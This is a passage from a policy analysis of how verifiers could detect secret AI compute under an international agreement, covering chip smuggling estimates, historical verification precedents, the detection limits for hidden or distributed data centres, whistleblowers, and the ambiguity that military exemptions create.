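Kondi also found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At the price the universities paid, that would be roughly 440 chips, less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's median. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the total because they include only chips that the documents explicitly mention. The report's largest figure is the $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed imported from 2022 to 2025, but the evidence concerns owners who may have ties to China and does not establish that all the hardware went there.

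Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips vary widely because they extrapolate from fragmentary evidence like this. In a 2025 working paper for the think tank CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist found 132 advertisements for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Server listings averaged about 1,200 chips where sellers described their stock. The advertisements implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, though Grunewald and Fist called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Two sellers could easily have advertised the same chips. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024.

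One fairly informative piece of the smuggling evidence is itself a residual. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would buy roughly 65,000 to 105,000 chips at $30,000 to $50,000 each, a price that includes each chip's share of the server cost.

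This subtraction works better than the world balance because the gap is more than five times the smaller figure, too large to plausibly come from rounding. But customs statistics can also disagree for ordinary reasons. If a server travels from Malaysia through Hong Kong to China, Malaysia may record Hong Kong as the destination while China records Malaysia as the origin. Epoch AI therefore describes the figures as consistent with smuggling. Tracing the gap to particular chips would require the shipping documents.

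### How much a determined state could divert

Smugglers are mostly trying to make money. A government that wanted a secret AI project could plan further ahead and might care less about cost. The most detailed public estimate of what such a government could obtain accompanies *Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. *Plan A* recommends that the United States and China agree to slow the development of superintelligent AI, and in the scenario they reach that agreement in 2029.

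Under Plan A, both governments would control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that the other side could audit. Large data centres are hard to hide, and the governments would trace the remaining chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the plan, says this should locate about 98.5% of all chips. Governments could track chips much better than Epoch AI because they could demand records of figures that outsiders have to estimate.

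The project estimated that China could still keep 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute at the start of the agreement for itself (80% interval). The median is roughly 0.5%, according to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, who thinks the figure is probably similar for a secret American project.

The estimate assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement and does it competently, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. The diversion counts as successful if the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation, so American officials might strongly suspect one and still be unable to prove it.

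This scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so even small percentages are large amounts of compute. The interval is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 1 million. The project's median was 1.5 million before allowing for the chance of detection. In the version of the scenario that includes a secret project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, five times the size of the cluster that would have triggered a report under the abandoned Commerce proposal.

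*Five counterintuitive insights* points out that as the world's total compute grows, a verifier has to account for a larger share of it to rule out a given amount of secret compute. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is 0.5% of a world total of 20.2 million but 0.05% of 200 million, so the estimates would have to become ten times more precise to find the same cluster.

The smuggling figures suggest that the top of the project's interval may be too low. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of smuggling, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is 1.4% of the 20.2 million in the world balance, and its median estimate is 3.3%. Some of the difference is reasonable, because the smuggling went on for two years under patchy enforcement, the chips went to many buyers, and much of it was discovered. But the interval assumes that the United States will become much better at stopping diversion than it has been. If the new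 policies worked only partly, a result above 1.4% would not be surprising.

China also makes some of its own chips, and American records are little help in tracking those. ChinaTalk estimates the compute available to China at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. This includes computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it is not a count of chips in China. Still, the range is 3 million H100-equivalents wide, which is more than several secret projects of the size in the scenario would use.

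Readers of the plan disagreed about whether either government would try to cheat. One doubted it, because governments frightened enough of AI to sign such an agreement would also fear a secret project of their own. This reader put the chance that espionage would uncover such a project at over 70%. Another replied that, however low the limit, each side could still gain an advantage by building something slightly more powerful than the agreement allowed. The second reader seems right about the incentives, but that doesn't settle how often governments would act on them.

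The sceptical reader also thought that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If so, a secret project without new supplies would shrink, and an estimate of its size at the start of the agreement would overstate its size later. Critics on the other side worried that 1.5 million H100-equivalents was far too much to leave unaccounted for. One cited an estimate of the human brain's computing power, about 10^15 FLOP/s, by which the secret project's hardware would equal at least 1.5 million brains. The project replied that a secret project of this size would have well under 1% of the world's compute and would therefore advance slowly.

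A secret project's speed would depend partly on what it could learn from others. Plan A would make almost all AI research public, and *Five counterintuitive insights* estimates that 38% of progress in capabilities would then be available to a secret project. It puts the overall risk that a secret project overtakes AI development under the agreement, or comes close enough to force the other side to act, at around 20%. Members of the AI Futures Project disagreed about how to model such projects, and the team says its remaining uncertainty is substantial.

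### When a discrepancy did expose something

Residual inference has worked in other fields. The successful cases had features that AI compute mostly lacks.

In May 1992, North Korea declared to the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990, from damaged fuel rods at Yongbyon. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium, the waste and dust from the equipment. Plutonium slowly decays into americium, which separation removes, so the amount of americium in a sample shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated several rounds of separation over about three years. The mixture of plutonium isotopes in the waste also did not match the declared product, so North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it had admitted.

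The discrepancy proved that North Korea's declaration was wrong, but the inspectors could not tell whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms. They asked to visit two sites that appeared to hold undeclared waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The method worked in North Korea because the material retained evidence of its history that North Korea could not easily alter and apparently did not expect anyone to read. Chips retain no comparable evidence. After a training run, the heat is gone and the same chips can start serving users the next day. The developer's logs remain, but the developer controls them. A finished model carries some traces of its training, which might expose a false declaration about that model, but they don't help find a secret project that never shows its model to anyone.

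CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, is a closer parallel to the world chip balance. The Montreal Protocol required countries to end almost all production by 2010, and they reported that they had. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that the amount of the gas in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000.

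A year later, Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace a large part of the rise to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, where emissions had grown by about 7,000 tonnes a year. Journalists and campaigners had meanwhile found Chinese factories using the gas to make insulating foam. Chinese authorities took action against producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back.

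Detection was much easier because winds mix the gas from every country, so a few stations can measure the world total without access to any factory. Scientists also know fairly well how fast the gas breaks down. The increase was large too, since an extra 13,000 tonnes was roughly a quarter of previous annual emissions, whereas 100,000 H100-equivalents would be 0.5% of the compute in the world balance. Because the researchers were looking for a change over time, steady sources such as leaks from old refrigerators mostly cancelled out.

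Computing leaves no trace that builds up in one place, as CFC-11 does in the atmosphere. Electricity use comes closest, but it is spread over many grids and mixed with every other use of power. A verifier could still look for changes, such as a country's residual suddenly growing after staying steady for years. But Nvidia's shipments nearly tripled in a year, so there is no steady period to compare with. The rise in CFC-11 was also suspicious in itself, because the ban left very little lawful new production to explain it. Under compute rules with broad exemptions, lawful exempt projects could explain a rise in the residual.

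The TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, depends on owners submitting their results. In 2021, specialists including Jack Dongarra, one of the ranking's compilers, concluded that China had two exascale supercomputers (capable of at least 10^18 operations a second) that it had not submitted. Frontier, an American machine, became the first exascale computer on the list in 2022.

The best evidence was a paper by Chinese researchers who had simulated a quantum circuit on a new Sunway supercomputer. They reported using nearly 42 million processor cores and reaching 1.2 × 10^18 operations a second in single precision, or 4.4 × 10^18 in mixed precision. These speeds gave a minimum for the machine's capacity. The work won the Gordon Bell Prize, one of the main awards in supercomputing. Leaving the machine off the list broke no rule, because entry was voluntary.

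The researchers revealed the machine because they wanted credit for their work. Some AI developers have the same incentive. DeepSeek, for example, published a detailed paper on V3. But people who train classified models generally can't publish, and people hiding an unlawful project have even more reason not to. The 2021 machine was also modest by current standards. Its mixed-precision speed roughly equaled the combined peak of 4,400 H100s, so a paper would now have to reveal a far larger project to matter as much.

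A sudden halt in publication can occasionally be evidence as well. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. He could infer this because physicists had published freely on fission until shortly before. The largest AI companies already keep most of their training methods secret for commercial reasons, so it would be much harder to notice if some of their researchers stopped publishing because they had moved to a military project.

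## How small or well hidden a facility can be before it is missed

A chip count may suggest that some chips are missing, but a verifier has to find the building that holds them to learn what they are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten asked how small such a building can be before it looks like any other, and concluded that verifiers can still find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, if nobody is hiding them. Below that size, the chances of finding a site fall quickly.

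### What sites of each size look like

The power figures in the table are based on 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, somewhat less than in the earlier worked example. The last column assumes 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What looks similar from outside | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large arrays of towers or chillers | Other large data centres, bitcoin mines | 1.3 × 10^27 |
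| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Few buildings of the same size | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings | 1.3 × 10^24 |

A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. The chips fit into about 2,000 square metres, the size of a supermarket. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, so small buildings rarely have them. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest.

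A site of 1,000 H100-equivalents is hard to identify by its cooling equipment. It needs only air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad. About 3% of the nearly 6 million commercial buildings in the United States, or more than 170,000, have central chillers. A site of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container, and 43% of commercial buildings have air-conditioning units like the ones it needs. Sharper pictures from aircraft don't help much, because they show the same equipment in more detail.

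Electricity records have a similar limit, because a utility can easily see a constant load of 10 megawatts without knowing what it is for. Data centres draw nearly constant power, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock, as do cryptocurrency mines. The EIA has identified 137 of these mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts.

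Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An inspectorate might manage to visit every data centre above 10 megawatts. Visiting every one above 0.1 megawatts would be much harder, and that count excludes cold stores and telephone exchanges with the same pattern of power use.

Facilities of these sizes can carry out training runs large enough to be regulated. At the rate in the table, a run at a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a month and California's threshold of 10^26 in under ten months. A run at a site with 1,000 could pass the EU threshold within a year.

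Knowing where to look for a data centre is also harder than recognising one in a picture. Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, said that some sites would be too obscure to appear in any news story or database, and that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite images to start failing at 10 megawatts, a tenth of that size.

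### The evidence for 10 megawatts

The 10-megawatt figure depends heavily on a program that Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts). At least one of these was a university cluster.

Four misses are weak evidence of where the limit is. A program that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the results fit a limit of 4 megawatts as well as one of 10. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis. That analysis shows that detection is possible at 10 megawatts, but it does not establish the smallest site a verifier could find with more effort.

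Intelligence agencies may already be better at detecting facilities than public researchers. Their methods may still need improvement, since the Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends that American agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without other countries' cooperation.

A verifier also needs to know how often such a program raises false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, a search of every commercial building in the United States would produce about 6,000 false alarms, several times the estimated number of data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide.

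### When a state hides the site

All of this assumes that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out an actively concealed site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger one would be difficult to hide. The chip balance gives a rough upper bound of about a million H100-equivalents, which is too loose to help find a particular building.

Concealment weakens some detection methods more than others. Electricity records help little if a site generates its own power. Intercepted communications reveal little about a training run at a single site, because the chips exchange most of their data inside the building. Vibration sensors can detect underground cooling equipment, but someone has to place them near a site already under suspicion.

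Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom, is a useful precedent. Western intelligence agencies, rather than IAEA inspectors, found it. The agencies say they had watched it for years before Iran told the IAEA about it in September 2009, when it was still under construction.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined whether a state could carry out a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater, and whether anyone would notice. Their paper, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, is the most detailed study of a single hiding place for AI chips. It found that power and cooling would be feasible. Existing undersea cables can carry well over the 150 to 200 megawatts the cluster would need, and seawater would carry off the heat.

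Maintenance is the main obstacle to running a large cluster in a sealed capsule on the seabed. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have one every half hour. Many repairs require a technician to unplug a part or clean a cable, which nobody can do inside the capsule.

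Microsoft sank a capsule of 864 servers off Orkney in 2018, and fewer than 1% of them failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land. But the capsule contained no GPUs, and a sealed atmosphere does not prevent the faults in optical connections that disrupt large AI clusters. A state could install many spares, but this would be very expensive and take a lot of time.

Such a site would be hard to detect once it was running. In most open coastal water, it would warm the surface by less than the temperature naturally varies. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away, so a verifier would usually have to place them inside the other state's territorial waters. Wind farms, ships and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so the verifier would probably also need sonar to confirm what was there.

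Construction would be much more visible. Only 14 to 17 countries can design and build full-sized submarines, and building the capsules requires similar skills. About 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle power cables. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can help find one that stops broadcasting. A cable that a state laid before an agreement took effect might escape notice, although repair ships would probably have to keep coming back.

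Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and disguised industrial buildings more likely than underwater ones, since technicians can walk in and equipment can arrive in ordinary lorries. Such sites may be easier to detect once they are operating, but building them attracts far less attention. The fairly reassuring findings about the seabed therefore don't apply to the hiding places a state is more likely to choose.

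A verifier could check some possible disguises by inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, suggests visiting every aluminium smelter to confirm that none has become a data centre. Smelters use comparable amounts of power to data centres, and satellite images show the power lines that supply them. This might work for smelters because there are few of them, but buildings with rooftop chillers are too numerous to visit.

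### Combining several methods

No single method is reliable, so most proposals combine several. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, compare this to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, so that one method covers the holes in another. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of them finds a site is

1 − ∏(1 − p)

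where p is each method's chance of success and ∏ means multiplying the results for all the methods. Suppose satellite images have a 60% chance of revealing a site, electricity records 40% and an insider 30%. The chance that all three fail is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%.

This is too hopeful if one decision can defeat several methods at once. When a government puts a data centre on a military base, it may also close the airspace, withhold the permits and meter readings, and hire only people with security clearance. Suppose governments do all of this at half of all sites and none of it at the other half. The averages for the three methods in the table below stay the same.

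| Method | Average | Unprotected sites | Protected sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 60% | 90% | 30% |
| Electricity records | 40% | 70% | 10% |
| Insider | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| At least one succeeds | 71% | 98.5% | 43% |

The overall chance of detection falls from 83% to 71%, and for the protected sites it is only 43%. A verifier who had tested the methods mainly on commercial data centres would be far too confident about finding military ones.

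Using several methods also produces more false alarms. If each of the three methods wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites, then about 900 of 30,000 data centres would receive at least one false flag. Requiring two methods to agree would cut that to about nine, but it would also reduce the chance of finding a real site from 83% to 40%, even if the methods were fully independent. A sensible verifier would probably investigate after a single flag but require more evidence before making an accusation.

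Hiding from one detection method can also increase exposure to another. Baker and colleagues point out that a state building underwater to avoid satellites might need one of the few companies with experience of such work, and that company's staff could disclose the project. In such cases the formula may underestimate the chance of detection.

### People who know about the site

Frontier AI projects have involved many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres.

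By the same formula, if each of 287 people has a 1% chance of revealing a secret project in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 94%. With 20 people, it is 18%. If careful vetting lowers each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance for 287 people falls to 25%. The per-person chances are invented, but this approach is clearly weakest against a small, loyal team.

Whistleblower programmes try to make each person more likely to speak up. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money shared $83 million after the bank settled for $415 million. Rewards work less well if a government can stop its employees from contacting anyone. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews, which would give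 every employee a routine chance to talk.

Interviews can also catch people who don't mean to reveal anything, because a group that lies has to keep its story consistent. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to a narrow, agreed scope to protect trade secrets. Espionage needs no such agreement, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. States with weaker agencies could rely on other states' stronger ones that had their own reasons to look.

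An employee of an undeclared commercial project has a violation to report and, in many countries, some legal protection for reporting it. Someone on a classified project can usually speak only to cleared officials, who in the United States include inspectors general and the intelligence committees of Congress. The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act but leaves national rules on classified information in place. If the project is exempt, there may be nothing unlawful to report, and employees may be unable to check whether an exemption they have heard about is genuine.

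An inspector would learn little from an engineer's refusal to answer questions in an interview, because an engineer on a classified project would have to refuse many of them, and so might one whose employer was falsely claiming an exemption. Spies can sometimes get past this secrecy. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and kept its purpose from the American public, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. A foreign state may therefore know about a project that is hidden from the country's own voters, but it often can't show others its evidence without endangering the source.

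A sudden silence in the journals, like the one Flyorov noticed in 1942, is now hard to spot, so some proposals would instead monitor where AI researchers work. If a dozen specialists in large-scale training moved to the same defence contractor, that would be worth noticing, but like a job advert, it would only hint at what they were doing.

AI could reduce the number of people able to reveal a secret project. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that a few researchers could direct thousands of AI workers, whose every input and output the company could record. It also argues that the public probably wouldn't believe a lone whistleblower, since dramatic claims about AI are common. A commenter replied that internal documents or model outputs would be more convincing than a bare claim. That seems right, but copying them from a classified project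 would usually be a serious crime. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain involved even if AI does all the engineering, because someone has to lead the project and maintain the data centre.

### Why the target is shrinking

Verifiers need to find smaller and smaller sites because training methods keep improving. At the average rate a RAND report gives for 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance drops tenfold in about 27 months, which is close to the threefold yearly fall mentioned earlier. If the training run took the same time, a capability that needed 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 10,000 after 27 months and 1,000 after four and a half years. That would move it from the top row of the first table to the third row, even if nobody tried to hide it.

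More efficient chips add to the problem by fitting more compute into the same power. By the earlier estimates for Colossus 1 and Eagle Mountain, 10 megawatts of IT power can run about 7,200 H100s, or enough newer B300s to equal about 11,400 H100s. The largest models may still need enormous sites, because leading developers keep using more compute, but a fixed limit on what anyone may build gets harder to verify every year. *Introducing Plan A* argues that agreements between rivals who don't trust each other become impossible once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous model, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers.

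A developer can also divide one training run among many sites. In an ordinary run, the chips exchange updates after almost every step, which requires very fast connections, so they are usually housed at one site. With a family of methods called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes, so they need to communicate far less.

These methods have improved quickly. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version from Google. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this version trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions and matched the quality of training in one data centre. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports that participants connected over the internet trained a 72-billion-parameter model. Both models are still much smaller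 than frontier models.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates training runs spread across sites that have only consumer-grade internet connections and no more than 16 H100-equivalents each, the size at which the draft treaty would require registration. The hardware would cost about $1.6 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26.

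The steep rise at the end comes from wasted compute, since the chips in the largest run would have to perform about 2.5 times the useful amount. Small sites also limit the size of the model, so the result would be only about as good as a well-planned run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in one data centre. The largest run would need more than 4,700 sites, and the people renting, powering and repairing them would add many more who could inform a verifier. The results extrapolate well beyond the largest experiments, although Rahman mostly chose pessimistic assumptions about efficiency.

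The 10^25 result is more worrying because it involves only 34 sites, at about three times the cost of a single data centre. Satellite images are already unreliable for sites hundreds of times larger than these, and larger sites waste less compute, so distributed training could undermine physical searches long before anyone needed sites this small. Distributed training does create regular traffic between sites, unlike a run in one building. But even after finding one site, a regulator might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger run.

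A reporting rule based on total training compute still applies when a training run is spread across 34 sites, but one based on cluster size may not, because the old Commerce proposal counted machines as one cluster only if fast networking joined them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. That seems plausible for runs near today's thresholds but much less so for the largest ones, given how sharply costs rise in Rahman's simulation.

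Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifiers should concentrate on tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced AI chips, and a record that begins at the factory works equally well whether a chip ends up in a cluster of 16 or 100,000. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly expect the search for hidden sites to fail before chip tracking does. But tracking new chips does not locate the millions already sold, so an agreement would have to begin with a search for those.

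## Why an exemption makes unexplained compute ambiguous

Suppose a verifier searching for existing chips finds a large AI cluster that appears in no disclosure. This proves a breach if every owner of such a cluster has to report it, but if military and state work is exempt, the owner may have done nothing wrong. The verifier can't tell from the building alone whether the exemption applies.

### What a detected cluster proves

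Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the problem. In an invented example, a verifier has a list of 1,000 suspect buildings in another country. Of these, 900 are ordinary commercial buildings, 80 hold exempt AI clusters and 20 hold undeclared ones. The verifier looks for an AI-like signature, such as heavy cooling equipment and a constant power load, which appears at 95% of AI sites and 5% of ordinary buildings.

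| What the building holds | Buildings | With the signature | Share of all signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business | 900 | 45 | 32% |
| Exempt cluster | 80 | 76 | 54% |
| Undeclared cluster | 20 | 19 | 14% |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 | 100% |

In the notation of Bayes' rule:

P(undeclared | signature) = (0.02 × 0.95) ÷ (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.08 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.95) = 0.019 ÷ 0.140 ≈ 14%

A building's signature is therefore about four times as likely to come from a lawful exempt site as from a breach, and more than twice as likely to come from a measurement error as from a breach.

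Now suppose the verifier's instruments recognise every AI cluster and never raise a false alarm. The 45 errors disappear, leaving 100 real clusters, of which 20 are undeclared and 80 are exempt. The chance that any one of them is a breach rises only to 20%. Sharper satellite images or better heat sensors cannot raise it further, because exempt and undeclared clusters produce the signature equally often, so detecting it leaves their ratio at four to one. In general, physical evidence can raise the chance of a breach to at most u ÷ (u + e), where u is the number of undeclared clusters and e the number of exempt ones.

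The result changes if the other country has declared its 80 exempt sites and the verifier can set them aside.

| Chance that a detected site is a breach | Exempt sites unknown | Exempt sites declared |
|---|---|---|
| Signature with errors | 14% | 30% |
| Perfect physical evidence | 20% | 100% |

Neither improvement achieves much alone. With an error-prone signature, ordinary buildings still account for most of the alarms after the exempt sites have gone.

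Evidence about a cluster's purpose can help distinguish a breach from an exempt project, which physical evidence can't do. Suppose a verifier obtains an invoice to a commercial customer, and such invoices are ten times as common at undeclared sites as at exempt ones. At a confirmed AI cluster, the invoice would raise the probability of a breach from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 71% (10 to 4). Perfect satellite imagery would leave it at 20%, because it could only confirm that the cluster exists.

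The exemption does little to weaken a verifier's conclusion that a building without the signature has no undeclared cluster. Only one of the 860 such buildings has one, so the verifier can still clear a building with confidence.

### The argument that exemptions defeat verification

A pessimist could go further and argue that nobody can verify an agreement with a military exemption at all. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

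1. Exempt projects use the same chips, and often the same sites, as projects that developers must report.
2. Outsiders cannot tell what the computing at a site is for.
3. Any unreported cluster might therefore be lawful, so no finding can establish whether a country is complying.

The claim about shared hardware is well supported. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a military strategy publication, one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. The article draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is a large fixed structure with an obvious use, whereas a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. An AI cluster is as visible as a silo, but its use is about as hard to determine as a fermenter's.

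The claim about purpose also looks right for most outsiders. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that a few cloud companies own most of the large data centres outside China and rent them to customers, so a chip's location and owner give limited information about its use. Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that one state cannot reliably obtain detailed knowledge of another's computing, so monitoring without cooperation is of limited use.

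Exemptions also conflict with the principle behind many proposed agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the rule that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under control. Verifiers who find hidden capacity either monitor it or dismantle it, but they could do neither with a cluster whose owner was entitled to keep it out of the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal and sovereignty obstacles out of their analysis, so their fairly optimistic conclusions about monitored sites assume no such entitlement exists.

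### How strong the argument is

Exempt compute may be only a small share of the total, and it may be possible to put an upper limit on that share. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that even classified programmes probably bought their chips through traceable channels. A small share would make physical evidence much more useful for identifying breaches. If the 1,000 suspect buildings included 5 exempt clusters instead of 80, perfect physical evidence would make a breach 80% likely.

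But a project that uses a small share of the world's chips can still be big. One per cent of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in the world chip balance is about 200,000, enough for two clusters of the size that the abandoned Commerce rule would have covered. Purchase records also miss chips that a ministry rents, and the government whose programme is in question holds those records. None of the five laws compared earlier limits how much compute an exempt project can use. Such a limit would answer much of the pessimist's argument if outsiders could check it, but an assurance that the programme is small would not.

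A state could also declare that a site exists while keeping its use secret, as France has done with its classified supercomputer. This would bring the verifier close to the right-hand column of the second table, but it would also create a new way to cheat, by listing sites as exempt under false pretences. If five of the 20 undeclared clusters were listed this way, the list would contain 85 sites, about 6% of them breaches, and a verifier who ignored listed sites would never find those five. The other 15 would still be exposed, which is far better than having no list. The next section covers how a state might prove more about a listed site without revealing its work.

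Intelligence services may know more than satellite analysts about what unexplained compute is for, because they can intercept messages or recruit someone on the project. Baker and colleagues treat national intelligence as one of six layers of verification. A state can use it without permission, but they call its effectiveness unclear and note that third parties have trouble checking its findings.

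A verifier without good intelligence can ask to visit a suspicious site. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat a refusal as a breach, or presume that it conceals one, as in nuclear non-proliferation. A military exemption weakens this approach considerably, because the operators of a lawful exempt site are just as likely to refuse a visit, and its engineers are just as likely to refuse to answer questions.

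The pessimist's conclusion fits less well when a domestic law is aimed only at commercial developers. New York's act, for example, covers nongovernmental developers, so an unreported federal cluster leaves no gap in the state's records. The regulator needs to know only whether a private developer has failed to report, and can ask the developer. Asking is much less useful where a contractor does commercial and classified work on the same machines. It also doesn't help a foreign government, which can't question the developer through a regulator and may care most about the host government's own projects.

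Requiring a finding that "establishes" compliance also sets a high standard. According to War on the Rocks, in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so either number would have left some doubt, and how much to accept was a political judgement. The two sides failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

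Negotiators can reduce the ambiguity a military exemption creates, unlike the ambiguity from earthquakes, because they write the exemption themselves. They can require notice of exempt sites or limit their size. Harack and colleagues go further and design their proposals on the assumption that militaries will use AI secretly and that treaties may have to cover even that use. They think a few years of serious work could make rules on data centre computing verifiable. If they are right, a blanket exemption is more a political choice than a technical necessity. The pessimist's argument is sound where exempt clusters are numerous and unannounced, but it doesn't apply to every exemption.

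### Relabelling projects and moving them

An exemption also gives developers a reason to describe civil work as defence work. A company that invents a defence purpose for a commercial model has failed to declare a project that isn't exempt, but one that takes on a real defence customer so that the project qualifies may be acting lawfully, even though this defeats the purpose of the rule.

Suppose the owners of five of the 20 undeclared clusters do the second of these. There are still 100 unreported clusters, but 85 are now exempt and only 15 are unlawful, so perfect physical evidence makes a breach 15% likely instead of 20%.

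Self-assessment, as in the AI Act, and vague wording, as in the Council of Europe convention, make relabelling easier. Nuclear safeguards have a similar weakness. They allow "non-proscribed" military uses of nuclear material, but InDepthNews reports that the term has no definition and that neither the treaty's review conferences nor the IAEA's board has tested it.

Relabelling has drawbacks that should keep it from becoming universal. A company that calls a model exclusively military cannot openly sell it to European businesses without notifying the Commission. A defence ministry may also ask for more control over the work than the company wants to give. Relabelling is more attractive when the company intends to keep the model to itself and the rule would otherwise cover internal use.

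Moving a project to a state site may not change which law applies, since a company that trains a model on a ministry's chips can still be the developer. But the move does remove evidence, such as public permits and the chip-hours in the company's own logs. Harack and colleagues list keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites, where possible, among their best practices for verification. An exemption encourages the opposite. The main limit on such moves is probably capacity, because most governments have far fewer AI chips than the largest companies.

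All of this reasoning is based on incentives. We can use it to identify rules that encourage abuse, but not to predict how many developers would abuse them.

### Assuming the worst about a rival

Each government knows the size of its own exempt programme but has to guess the size of its rival's. In the invented country from the first section, exempt projects used only 200,000 of the 300,000 H100-equivalents that another state could not explain. A cautious defence planner in the other state might prepare for a military project that used all 300,000.

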